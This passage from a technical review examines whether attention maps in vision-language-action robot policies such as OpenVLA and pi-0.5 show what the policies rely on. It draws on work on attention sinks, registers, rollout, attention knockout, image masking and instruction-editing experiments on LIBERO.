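Enlarging the outline cannot lower the mass or the peak-hit rate. It can lower IoU, but in this example only if fewer than six of the top patches lie on the arm. Including the arm therefore raises all three scores for almost any map that gives the robot some attention, even if attention to the bottle is unchanged. Shi and colleagues report IoU for the objects alone and for the robot and objects together, but they report mass and peak hits only for the combined outline. Readers need the area of that outline to interpret those two scores.

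These chance levels are also correct only if an uninformative map favours no part of the image. Robots mostly work near the middle of the camera view, so a policy that always attends to the centre will score above chance without recognising anything. A stricter baseline scores each map against outlines from other scenes, which keeps the advantage of attending to the centre but removes any match to the object in the map's own scene.

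### The debate over attention as explanation

A high score, even against a strict baseline, shows where the attention weights lie. In 2019, language researchers disputed whether such weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text, weighted its words in a single attention layer and produced a label or an answer. They argued that if attention explains the output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different output.

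Jain and Wallace found that attention did not consistently match a gradient-based measure of importance. The rank correlation between the two averaged about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts. They also searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

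Agreement was much better, around 0.65 on both tasks, in simpler networks that encode each word separately. In the recurrent networks, the vector at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. The patch tokens of a VLA policy likewise contain information about other patches.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. When they set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest, their main model's decision changed in fewer than 15% of test cases on each of four datasets. They then removed vectors one at a time until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between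 words, a gradient-based order took fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the cases. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that another possible explanation does not disqualify the first, because attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

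They also proposed tests for individual models. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights and retrains the model. On a news task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task could not show whether attention explains anything. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test transfers the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. The learned weights therefore carried information about which words matter that was useful outside the model that produced them.

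The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map does not identify the unique cause of a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still be informative. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites the more practical objection that researchers who want to measure importance already have methods designed for it.

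Robot policies probably pass the equal-weights test. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, averaging all patch tokens, which is close to weighting every part of the image equally, cut success by more than two thirds. But a policy has dozens of attention layers, while these text models had one or two, so a policy's attention maps could more easily be misleading.

### Vector size, mixing and sign

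A token's attention weight differs from its influence partly because tokens pass on vectors of different lengths. Jiang and colleagues' contribution measure for pi-0.5 takes these lengths into account. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that weight and length partly offset each other in BERT. Separator tokens, which mark the ends of passages, receive very large weights but have short vectors. The more weight they receive, the shorter their vectors tend to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation is only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. However, length leaves out direction, so two long vectors can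 cancel each other, and later layers may not use what a long vector adds.

The mixing of patch tokens requires a different correction. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the weights back through the layers with a method called attention rollout. Each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector, which they represent by giving half the weight to the token itself. They then multiply the layers together:

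$$\tilde A_\ell=\left(\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I\right)\tilde A_{\ell-1}$$

Here $W_\ell$ contains the attention weights of layer $\ell$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the product starts from $\tilde A_0=I$. Suppose that in the first layer the ketchup patch places 60% of its attention on the basket and 40% on itself, and in the second layer an action token places 80% of its attention on the ketchup patch. Rollout halves the 80% to 0.4 and splits that into 0.28 for the ketchup and 0.12 for the basket.

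Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, importance had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a larger sentiment classifier, they measured importance with gradients, and both correlations were close to 0.1.

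Rollout also follows information that reaches the action through the text. In OpenVLA, an action token can get information about the bottle's appearance from the word "ketchup" without attending to the bottle. A map of direct attention from action tokens to patches omits this route, and OpenVLA still completes some tasks when researchers block that direct attention. But rollout ignores the lengths of the vectors and assumes an equal split between old and new information. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in causal models it favours early tokens, because more tokens can attend to them. OpenVLA's patches come before the prompt, so without a correction, rollout would exaggerate the role of the image, especially its first patches. Rollout also traces information back only to the tokens that enter the backbone, after the vision encoders have mixed information between patches.

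Neither correction identifies which heads matter for the output, or whether an input supports the output or counts against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, argue that a plain average over heads distorts the map because heads differ in importance. They multiply each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output $y$ changes with that weight, before averaging over the $H$ heads:

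$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A head that attends strongly to the ketchup but has no effect on $y$ contributes nothing to the result. Chefer and colleagues combine the results across layers much as rollout does. Darwish and colleagues use a gradient-weighted map for robot policies.

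Gradient weighting was designed for models that assign a label, where $y$ is the score of that label. An OpenVLA action has seven numbers, and the map for closing the gripper may differ from the map for moving left, so the researcher has to choose an output or combine several. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If the policy gives an action token a probability so near 1 that a slight change in attention barely affects it, the gradient is close to zero even for the patches that made the probability high. The formula also discards negative values, so the map omits evidence against the action.

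### Sinks and registers

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive heavy attention whatever the input. In language models, these are often punctuation marks or the token that marks the start of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token holds information useful to that head. One explanation for sinks is that the surplus weight goes to a token that adds very little to the head's output.

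Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found sinks among the image tokens of VLMs. The same few patches, mostly in the background, received high weights whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Their hidden states contained extreme values in the same dimensions as the start token's. Kang and colleagues measure this with

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2}}$$

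where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $D$ contains the few dimensions in which sinks stand out, numbers 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2. They count a token as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, this means that one number accounts for about a tenth of the squared length. OpenVLA's backbone is also Llama 2, so the same test could work there if robot training has not moved the sinks to other dimensions.

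Preventing the text from attending to these patches barely changed the VLMs' performance, whereas blocking the same number of random patches lowered it considerably. When Kang and colleagues multiplied each weight by its vector, the sink patches also contributed much less than other patches. The surplus weight may still serve a purpose, because the model could no longer produce usable answers when the researchers moved 60% of the weight on all sinks, including those that are text tokens, to the other image tokens in every head. Making the same change only in heads that focus on the image improved results slightly.

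A sink affects the three scores differently. Suppose that in every frame the ketchup receives 20% of the image attention and one background patch receives 30%. The peak-hit rate is then zero, although the ketchup may be the most-attended object. Mass is 20%, but would be 29% without the sink, because the ketchup would have 20 of the remaining 70 points. IoU hardly changes, since the sink takes only one of the 26 places. If fine-tuning weakens the sink, mass and peak hits can rise without any change in how the policy divides its remaining attention. If the sink lies inside the outline of the robot arm, it raises the arm's mass and peak-hit rate.

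A few image patches can take a large share of a robot policy's attention. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a policy for a simulated household challenge, reports that the 12 most-attended patches took 31.9% of all image attention. A single patch took up to 29% of the attention on the right wrist camera.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in image encoders, which reuse some patch tokens in uninformative background areas for internal computation. These tokens have unusually long vectors and appear as bright specks in attention maps. Training with a few extra tokens, called registers, gave the encoder another place for this computation and produced much cleaner maps. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the specks without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons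 that cause them. Correcting a map this way is better than smoothing it, because a repurposed patch has also lost information about its own part of the image.

The household policy's developers added eight registers per camera to its vision encoder, four spare tokens to the action expert and an artificial sink to every attention layer. In an example from the later model, attention follows a bag of popcorn the robot reaches for. The pictures with and without the additions use different colour scales, so they cannot be used to compare how strongly the policy attends to the object.

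Heavy attention to a fixed position is not enough to identify a sink. *VLA Knows Its Limits* found that the first and last action tokens in a planned sequence attract much of the attention from the other action tokens, and called them "radial action sinks". *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) tested this in pi-0.5 by altering the tokens. It found that they attract attention because of their position, but the vectors they pass on are not inert. Discarding these tokens as sinks would remove information the policy may use.

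### Right place, wrong answer

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues corrected for sinks by dividing the attention map for a question by the map for the prompt "Write a general description of the image", which cancels high weights that appear in both maps. The correction is rough because a patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as one whose weight rises from 0.01 to 0.02.

One test uses questions about text in photographs, for which the dataset marks the answer with a box. The attention ratio divides the total attention inside that box by the average total over all boxes of the same size in the image, so its chance level is 1 regardless of box size. In four VLMs, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers. It was similarly high for questions the models answered correctly and those they got wrong.

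The models often failed because the text was too small to read. LLaVA-1.5 was right 39% of the time when the answer covered less than 0.5% of the image and 51% of the time when it covered at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the marked area raised accuracy on these small answers to 70%. On a 16-by-16 grid, 0.5% of the image is little more than one patch. A policy could similarly attend to the right grocery item without being able to read its label, so even a perfect attention score would not show that it had identified the ketchup.

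*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a comparable result in a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the prompt most strongly favored that word, the model gave the forbidden word 1.1% of its attention when it went on to use it and 1.2% when it avoided it. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal rather than a measure of how the model uses the information.

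### Testing the map itself

Computer vision researchers have developed checks for heat maps that also apply to attention scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) assumes that a map meant to explain a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and compares the maps. Another retrains the network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that produced similar maps despite these changes. Such maps can look convincing because they pick out edges in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

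*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The researchers therefore built images with several objects and trained separate networks to classify different objects. In these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave clearly different maps for a random network.

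To test whether the instruction directs a robot policy's attention, a researcher can take one image containing ketchup and milk, ask for each item in turn, and score both attention maps against both items' outlines. If the map from the action tokens scores equally well on the ketchup under either request, the instruction is not directing attention there, and the score may reflect the bottle's position or its prominence in the scene. Scoring the pretrained VLM on the same images would show how much of the match existed before robot training, and scoring a copy with random weights would show how much comes from the outlines and the architecture alone.

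## Where fine-tuned policies attend

Kachaev and colleagues found that attention maps from a fine-tuned OpenVLA are diffuse and often miss the relevant object. Shi and colleagues report that fine-tuning shifts the attention of OpenVLA and pi-0.5 away from the background and towards the robot and the objects it handles. These findings seem to conflict, but both may be correct because the studies used different tokens, layers, images and comparison models.

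### Example maps from OpenVLA's middle layers

Kachaev and colleagues showed the same robot scene to Qwen2.5-VL, OpenVLA after ordinary fine-tuning, and OpenVLA fine-tuned with the alignment loss, and asked each model "Do you see plate?" Their maps show attention over the image at layers 15 to 18, which are within the range (layers 14 to 24) where they found attention strongest and most closely tied to objects. Qwen2.5-VL's attention concentrated on the plate. In ordinary OpenVLA, attention spread into the background and sometimes settled on other objects, while the aligned model's maps were sharp. A second example, with a question about a hamburger or baguette, showed the same pattern.

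The only evidence is example pictures. The researchers give no attention scores and do not explain how they chose the examples. They also do not say which token's weights the maps show. It was presumably a text token, because the question mentions no action.

The choice of comparison model is a larger problem. OpenVLA was built from Prismatic, which Kachaev and colleagues included in their other tests, but here they used Qwen2.5-VL instead. Qwen2.5-VL beat Prismatic in six of the eight domains of their VL-Think questions, including shapes, where it scored 0.81 against 0.59. Prismatic's maps might have been diffuse before any training on robot data. The comparison also omits the pretrained OpenVLA, so even if the maps did deteriorate, it is unclear whether this happened during broad robot training or the final fine-tuning.

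The two fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA are a fairer comparison, because they were trained on the same demonstrations with the same settings apart from the alignment loss. In these examples, the loss clearly changed the maps. But it acts on the patch tokens at layer 16, and the maps shown are from layers around that one. Training each patch token to resemble a strong image encoder's features may make the plate easier to distinguish from the table without restoring whatever link between word and object Prismatic had.

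Kachaev and colleagues call the diffuse pattern an attention sink, but a sink in the usual sense makes an attention map concentrated, not diffuse. To show that OpenVLA has sinks, they would need to find high attention on the same patches for both "plate" and "hamburger".

### Attention scores from LIBERO rollouts

Shi and colleagues measured attention while fine-tuned policies performed the multi-step tasks in LIBERO's Long suite. At every step, they averaged the action tokens' attention on each image patch and compared the result with the simulator's outlines of the robot and the relevant objects. They also report the attention mass and peak-hit rate for the objects alone in an appendix.

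| Score over full rollouts | OpenVLA | pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass, robot and objects | 0.588 | 0.633 |
| Attention mass, objects only | 0.248 | 0.258 |
| Attention IoU, robot and objects | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| Attention IoU, objects only | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| Peak-hit rate, robot and objects | 0.960 | 0.635 |
| Peak-hit rate, objects only | 0.360 | 0.421 |

OpenVLA's peak-hit rate of 96% is not strong evidence that it attends to the right things, because most of the hits were on the robot alone. Its most-attended patch lay on a relevant object in only 36% of frames and on the robot alone in 60%. For pi-0.5, the patch lay on an object in 42% of frames, on the robot alone in 21%, and on neither in 37%.

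Shi and colleagues interpret the difference as broad attention in pi-0.5 and concentrated attention in OpenVLA. Attention sinks in the background could produce the same result, because they can lower the peak-hit rate much more than the attention mass. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* reports such sinks in a policy based on pi-0.5.

The outlines may also differ between the two models. For pi-0.5, the hit rates for the gripper, the arm and the objects add up exactly to the combined rate of 0.635. For OpenVLA, they add up to 1.19, although each frame has only one peak, so some patches must count towards more than one region, perhaps because the gripper and an object both touch them. This makes small differences between the models' scores hard to interpret.

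None of the scores comes with the area of the outlines or a comparison with outlines from other scenes. An attention mass of 0.59 is about three times the chance level if the robot and objects cover a fifth of the image, but only about 1.2 times if they cover half.

The scores also measure only how attention is divided within the image. In pi-0.5, Shi and colleagues found that roughly 19% of the action tokens' attention goes to the wrist camera and 9% to the main camera. Much of the rest goes to the start-of-text token, which acts as an attention sink. If the scores cover both cameras, a mass of 0.633 is about 18% of the action tokens' total attention.

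Only fine-tuned policies have scores, so the claim that fine-tuning moved attention away from the background rests on example maps of pretrained and fine-tuned policies at early, middle and late moments of a task. In the representative pi-0.5 example, the pretrained policy ran for 520 steps and failed, while the fine-tuned one finished in 231. If the maps come from those two runs, they show different situations. A policy whose arm never reaches the pot gets fewer views of the robot and object close together. Running both policies on the same recorded images would remove this difference.

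### How both findings can be true

OpenVLA's scores partly reconcile the studies. On average, three quarters of its image attention falls outside the relevant objects. A viewer looking for a bright area on one object could reasonably call such a map diffuse, even though more than half of the attention falls on the robot and objects together.

Where attention appears can also depend on which token it is measured from. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) describes a robot policy with action tokens and a separate task token that supplies information about the task. When the robot has to place a fan on a pad, the task token attends more to the fan and the pad, while the action tokens attend more to the arm, the gripper and the area around them. In OpenVLA, attention from a question about a plate could likewise become less precise while attention from the action tokens becomes more useful for control.

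Even maps of attention from action tokens do not always support the finding of Shi and colleagues. *GuidedVLA* (2026) reports that this attention often spreads over irrelevant background, and therefore trains the policy to direct it towards objects. The evidence is again an example map, which shows that diffuse action attention occurs but not how often.

Attention also differs between layers. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) examined how instruction tokens attend to the image in pi-0, whose backbone has 18 layers. In the early layers, attention was almost uniform. In layers 8 to 13, it concentrated on particular regions that depended on the instruction. From layer 14 onwards, it collapsed onto attention sinks, producing sharp maps that no longer depended on the content of the image. A researcher who looked only for sharp maps would therefore choose the wrong layers. Layers 8 to 13 are at about the same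 relative depth as the useful range that Kachaev and colleagues found in OpenVLA, which has 32 layers.

Shi and colleagues, however, found that action tokens in pi-0.5 had the strongest connection to the image at layer 14. This does not contradict the result for pi-0, since the models and tokens differ, but it shows that a layer suited to one type of token may not suit another. When they describe the attention scores, they do not name the layers they used.

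The studies also differ in which stages of training they compare. Kachaev and colleagues compare a VLM with no robot training to a fine-tuned policy, whereas Shi and colleagues, in their example maps, compare a pretrained VLA to its fine-tuned version. Attention could become less precise during broad robot training and then improve with fine-tuning on particular tasks, though the improvement might not extend beyond those tasks. Shi and colleagues tested policies on tasks from their fine-tuning data, while Kachaev and colleagues describe attention failures under unfamiliar conditions.

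A single experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would run Prismatic, the pretrained OpenVLA and the fine-tuned OpenVLA on the same recorded images, half from familiar scenes and half from unfamiliar ones, with the same instructions. They would extract attention maps from the object's name at every layer of all three models, and also from the action tokens of the two policies. They would then score attention to the requested object, other objects, the gripper and the arm separately, and compare each score with the one for outlines from other scenes.

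A fall in attention from the name to the object between Prismatic and the fine-tuned policy would support Kachaev and colleagues, while a rise in attention from the action tokens to the robot and objects between the two policies would support Shi and colleagues, and both could happen. Shi and colleagues have already drawn maps from individual instruction words before and after fine-tuning, so scoring those maps against the outlines would be a good start.

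### From the stove to the moka pot

One task in the Long suite asks the robot to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. Shi and colleagues split each rollout in half to approximate the two subgoals, and found that pi-0.5's attention moved from the stove in the first half to the pot in the second. OpenVLA's attention shifted similarly. They conclude that the policies implicitly represent the order of the task.

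The scores across all ten tasks give some support for a shift in attention between the two halves of a task. Objects relevant to the current half received about 20% of OpenVLA's image attention and 22% of pi-0.5's. The scores for full rollouts count the objects from both halves at every step, which adds only five percentage points for OpenVLA and four for pi-0.5, so objects that belonged only to the other half received little attention. Those objects may also have covered less of the image, and without their areas the size of the preference is unknown.

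The gripper's position could also explain this shift. The robot has to reach for the stove first and the pot second to complete the task. A policy that always attends to the area around its gripper would produce the same sequence of maps without representing the order of the subgoals. OpenVLA's attention peaks fall mostly on the robot, which fits this explanation.

Training on motion planning had a related effect. *Lift, See, Act* (2026) found that a vision encoder's early-layer attention was dispersed before this training, but afterward was clearer around the hand and also appeared on the object the hand was interacting with. These are also example maps, but they suggest that learning to control movement can draw attention to an object because the hand is there.

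To separate the two explanations, a researcher could start the gripper beside the moka pot and record attention before the arm moves. If the policy already attends to the stove, the gripper's position cannot be the reason. The researcher could also keep the image fixed and ask only for the pot. If attention stays on the stove, the order of the subgoals in the instruction is not directing it. Such a failure is plausible, given that in one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the requested object and attention stayed on the original one.

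At each step, Darwish and colleagues record the share of attention on the objects named in the instruction, the most-attended other object, all remaining objects and the gripper. Their method would show whether attention to the pot rises before the gripper reaches it, but the pot and the stove would have to be scored separately. The instruction for this task names both, so the method would otherwise combine them into one share.

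### Registers in pi-0's vision encoder

Some misplaced attention may come from the vision encoder. *Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that pi-0's encoder has the artifacts that Darcet and colleagues described, which are patches in the background or on unrelated objects that have unusually long vectors and stand out in attention maps. Cui and colleagues argue that robot training contributes to the problem by teaching the encoder where objects are, how far away they are and how their surfaces are shaped. In their account, the tokens that describe the whole image have too little room for this information, so the encoder stores the surplus in patches that show little of interest.

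The researchers gave the encoder four registers. For the first 4,000 training steps, they trained only the registers, which add 4,608 parameters. For another 16,000 steps, they also trained the encoder's last four layers. Throughout this stage, they used pi-0's ordinary action loss. In their examples, the bright patches in the background largely disappear and attention falls on the objects the robot needs.

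Three sets of linear probes were then trained to predict an object's location, its depth and the orientation of surfaces. One set used the class token, which summarises the image, another used the average of the patch tokens, and the third used the registers. The registers gave the best results for all three properties, with normalised scores above 0.70 on held-out data. Scores stopped improving beyond four registers. With too few registers, the robot sometimes performed worse than the original pi-0.

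The probes show that the registers contain spatial information, but averaging the patch tokens puts them at a disadvantage by hiding which ones respond to the object. A probe that reads all 256 patch tokens separately might find the object more accurately than one that reads the registers. The researchers also report no control task for these probes.

The probes also do not test whether the surplus information had been in the background patches, because the average combines the unusual patches with all the others. Darcet and colleagues used a more direct test. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which tries to reproduce their results, describes how they compared tokens with long vectors to ordinary tokens at reconstructing the pixels of a single patch and at classifying the whole image from a single token. They concluded that tokens with long vectors hold little local information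 but more information about the image as a whole. Testing such tokens in pi-0 for location and depth, before and after robot training, would show whether the training had put spatial information there.

Cui and colleagues also removed the trained registers and report an average drop of 4.45 points in LIBERO success, measured against the original pi-0, which succeeded in 94.2% of trials. The policy with registers averaged 97.2%, and 89.7% without them, so removing them lowered success by about 7.5 points. The policy depends on its registers, but the drop does not show what information they carry, because removing almost any part that a network relied on during training can disrupt it.

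Attention maps from the complete system, AtVLA, are weaker evidence that registers alone correct attention, because its final training stage also rewards attention inside annotated regions. Cui and colleagues say they added this reward because the action loss by itself might leave attention on prominent backgrounds or fixed sinks.

### Inherited artifacts and useful outliers

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* traced similar artifacts to its pretrained SigLIP vision encoder. The encoder adds a position embedding to each patch, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Even before robot training, a few of these vectors were extremely long, including one with a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. The same grid positions were therefore bright in the maps for all three cameras, whatever the cameras showed, and the average maps from different episodes had a correlation of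 0.97. Pi-0 uses the same kind of SigLIP encoder, so some of its artifacts may also come from pretraining.

Adding registers did not solve the problem in this policy. Early in training, the registers had barely changed and the unusual patches were still there. The developers then copied the longest position embeddings into the registers and replaced the originals with the average of their neighbours. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the previously unreadable maps followed objects and grippers. The developers found them useful for debugging but report no evidence that the change improved the robot's success rate.

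Robot training may still strengthen such outliers, which are tokens with unusually long vectors. *Acting Through Registers* (2026) compared video models with FastWAM, a robot policy built from one, and found that the outliers were more pronounced and more consistent in the policy. The researchers masked tokens to see how the predicted actions changed, and concluded that the outliers take part in generating actions. Removing them from an attention map as noise could therefore hide part of what the policy uses.

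*RetoVLA* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a policy that passes register tokens to its action network. Replacing the registers with random noise lowered the success rate considerably. The registers received heavy attention in both successful and failed runs, so attention to them does not indicate whether the robot will succeed. With the registers in use, the maps show less attention on tables and walls and more on grippers and target objects.

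Part of such a gain can come from how attention is scored, as it can when a sink weakens. If registers take attention from the background and the researcher excludes the registers from the image total, an object's share of that total rises even though the attention it receives has not changed. Comparisons between policies with and without registers should therefore also report the object's share of all attention.

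*Acting Through Registers* gave the action network only the registers. With an additional training loss that kept the image tokens informative about the scene, the outliers disappeared from those tokens and became concentrated in the registers. The policy performed about as well as one that received both the registers and the image tokens. The register-only policy has no direct attention map over the image to score, because its action network receives no image patches.

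## What happens when attention, image regions or activations are changed

Linear probes and attention maps describe an undisturbed run, so they cannot show whether the arm would have moved differently without the information they identify. To test this, researchers change one thing in the policy or its inputs, keep the rest the same and compare what the robot does.

These experiments test two different claims, neither of which implies the other. A route through the network is necessary for a task if the robot fails when researchers block it. An activation is sufficient for a behaviour if copying it into another run produces that behaviour. If the word "ketchup" influences the arm's movements through two routes, blocking either one alone may not change the robot's behaviour, even though the policy normally uses both.

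### Blocking attention

Shi and colleagues used attention knockout to test whether the policies need attention between particular tokens. They added a large negative number to the attention scores between chosen tokens before the softmax converted the scores into weights, which made those weights zero. They did this in every layer. They stopped image and text tokens from attending to each other while pi-0.5 processed its inputs, and they stopped the action tokens from attending to the image or to the text while either policy generated an action. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes per suite.

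| Policy and blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| pi-0.5, action to image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| pi-0.5, action to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| pi-0.5, between image and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| pi-0.5, between image and text, and action to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
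| OpenVLA, none | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, action to image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA, action to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA still succeeded in 44% of Spatial episodes when its action tokens could not attend to the image. It did need the image, because success fell to zero on every suite when the researchers removed the image from the first stage. The visual information must have reached the action tokens through the text tokens, and a map of attention from action tokens to image patches does not show that route.

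For the same reason, the zeros after blocking the text do not show that OpenVLA depends on the instruction. Blocking the text cuts off the whole prompt, including fixed words such as "What action should the robot take to", and any visual information the prompt tokens hold.

In pi-0.5, the instruction also reaches the action tokens indirectly. The policy needs the instruction to tell the Goal suite's ten tasks apart, yet it succeeded in 96.5% of episodes when the action tokens could not attend to any text. The instruction must have reached them through the image tokens. Blocking the exchange between image and text instead reduced success to 11.5%, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that pi-0.5's reliance on vision "limits the functional role of language", but the Goal results suggest that much of language's effect on the actions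 passes through the image tokens.

Blocking attention can also lower success for reasons other than the loss of needed information. On the Long suite, pi-0.5's success fell to zero when the exchange between image and text was blocked. It rose to 71.5% when attention from action to text was blocked as well, even though image and text still could not exchange information. Without input from the image, the text tokens were probably in states that the action expert had not been trained on, and the policy did better when it could not attend to them. The drop to zero is therefore poor evidence that the Long tasks need the exchange between image and text.

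Blocking attention to some tokens shifts weight to the others, because the remaining weights still add up to 1. Blocking only the start-of-text token and the final newline lowered pi-0.5's success on the Long suite from 93.5% to 57.5%, while blocking the words of the instruction lowered it only to 86.0%. The start token is an attention sink, so blocking it shifts a lot of weight to other tokens. Shi and colleagues treat the small effect of blocking the instruction, which lowers pi-0.5's success by only 1.3 points on average, as a sign that the collapses are specific to certain routes. A closer control would block other tokens that receive as much attention as the image does.

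They also blocked attention in single layers and in windows of three, five or seven layers to locate the important connections. Blocking attention at one point may have no effect because a token's vector carries forward what earlier layers added to it. Even so, cutting action-to-image attention at the most vulnerable point reduced pi-0.5's success rate on the Long suite to 4%. OpenVLA had several vulnerable regions, which suggests that it spreads this information over more layers.

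### Hiding parts of the image

Changing the camera image does not interfere with the network's internal workings. Shi and colleagues hid the target object, the gripper, the whole robot or the background throughout each episode, filling the hidden region with the surrounding colour, black or a coarse mosaic. The table gives the average drop in success rate across the four LIBERO suites, in percentage points. Without masks, the average success rate was 86.6% for pi-0.5, 69.5% for OpenVLA and 96.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

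| Hidden region and fill | pi-0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, surrounding colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Target, black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Target, mosaic | 29.2 | 13.9 | 18.5 |
| Gripper, surrounding colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper, black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot, surrounding colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Whole robot, black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Whole robot, mosaic | 18.6 | 66.9 | 4.2 |
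| Background, mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Pi-0.5's success rate falls most when the target is removed from the image, and OpenVLA's falls most when the robot is removed. These drops are not comparable with those from the knockout experiment, because the undisturbed policies had different success rates in the two experiments. On the Long suite, undisturbed pi-0.5 succeeded in 75.0% of episodes in the image-removal experiment and 93.5% in the knockout experiment.

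A robot may fail on a masked image because it lacks information or because the image looks unlike anything in its training data. Comparing different fills helps to separate these causes. pi-0.5 lost only 6.7 points when the gripper was filled with solid black, which looks unfamiliar but still shows where the gripper is. It lost 52.9 points when the gripper was painted out of the image, probably because it could no longer tell where the gripper was. When the whole robot was masked, OpenVLA lost at least 66 points with each of the three fills, including the mosaic, which preserves the arm's rough shape. These results don't separate the two causes, since OpenVLA may need fine details of the arm or may fail because the robot looks unfamiliar.

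Black masks also mark the target, so a policy can reach for the only black shape on the table without recognising the object. On the Object suite, pi-0.5 succeeded in 61.6% of episodes with the target blackened and in 13.0% with it painted out.

When the target object was painted out of the image, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 57.0% of Object episodes, and another policy, X-VLA, completed 94.2%. Unless the masks left visible traces, these policies inferred the target's position from the rest of the scene. These successes are stronger evidence of memorised positions than failures would be of object recognition, because a policy that located the target only as some shape, without recognising what it was, would also fail.

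Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by rendering the scene again with a different grocery item in the target's place, so that the image still looks ordinary. They could also put a mask of the same size on an empty part of the table to see how much harm the masking itself does.

### Changing or emptying the instruction

Shi and colleagues also edited seven instructions from the Long suite. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, and replacing "book" with "mug" lowered it from 90% to 30%. Replacing "tomato sauce" with "ketchup" changed it from 55% to 60%. They conclude that text has limited influence and that the policy often keeps doing the original task. But they do not specify which policy they tested. They also do not say whether success means completing the original task or the edited one, so a high score after an edit could mean either that the policy ignored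 the edit or that it followed it.

An empty instruction avoids this problem, because the original task is the only one to score. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests five policies this way. The table shows the success rate with the correct instruction in brackets.

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 31.6% (91.0%) | 5.8% (92.6%) | 55.0% (91.0%) |
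| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.0% (100.0%) | 12.0% (98.0%) | 58.0% (92.0%) |
| X-VLA | 60.0% (100.0%) | 10.0% (94.0%) | 48.0% (98.0%) |
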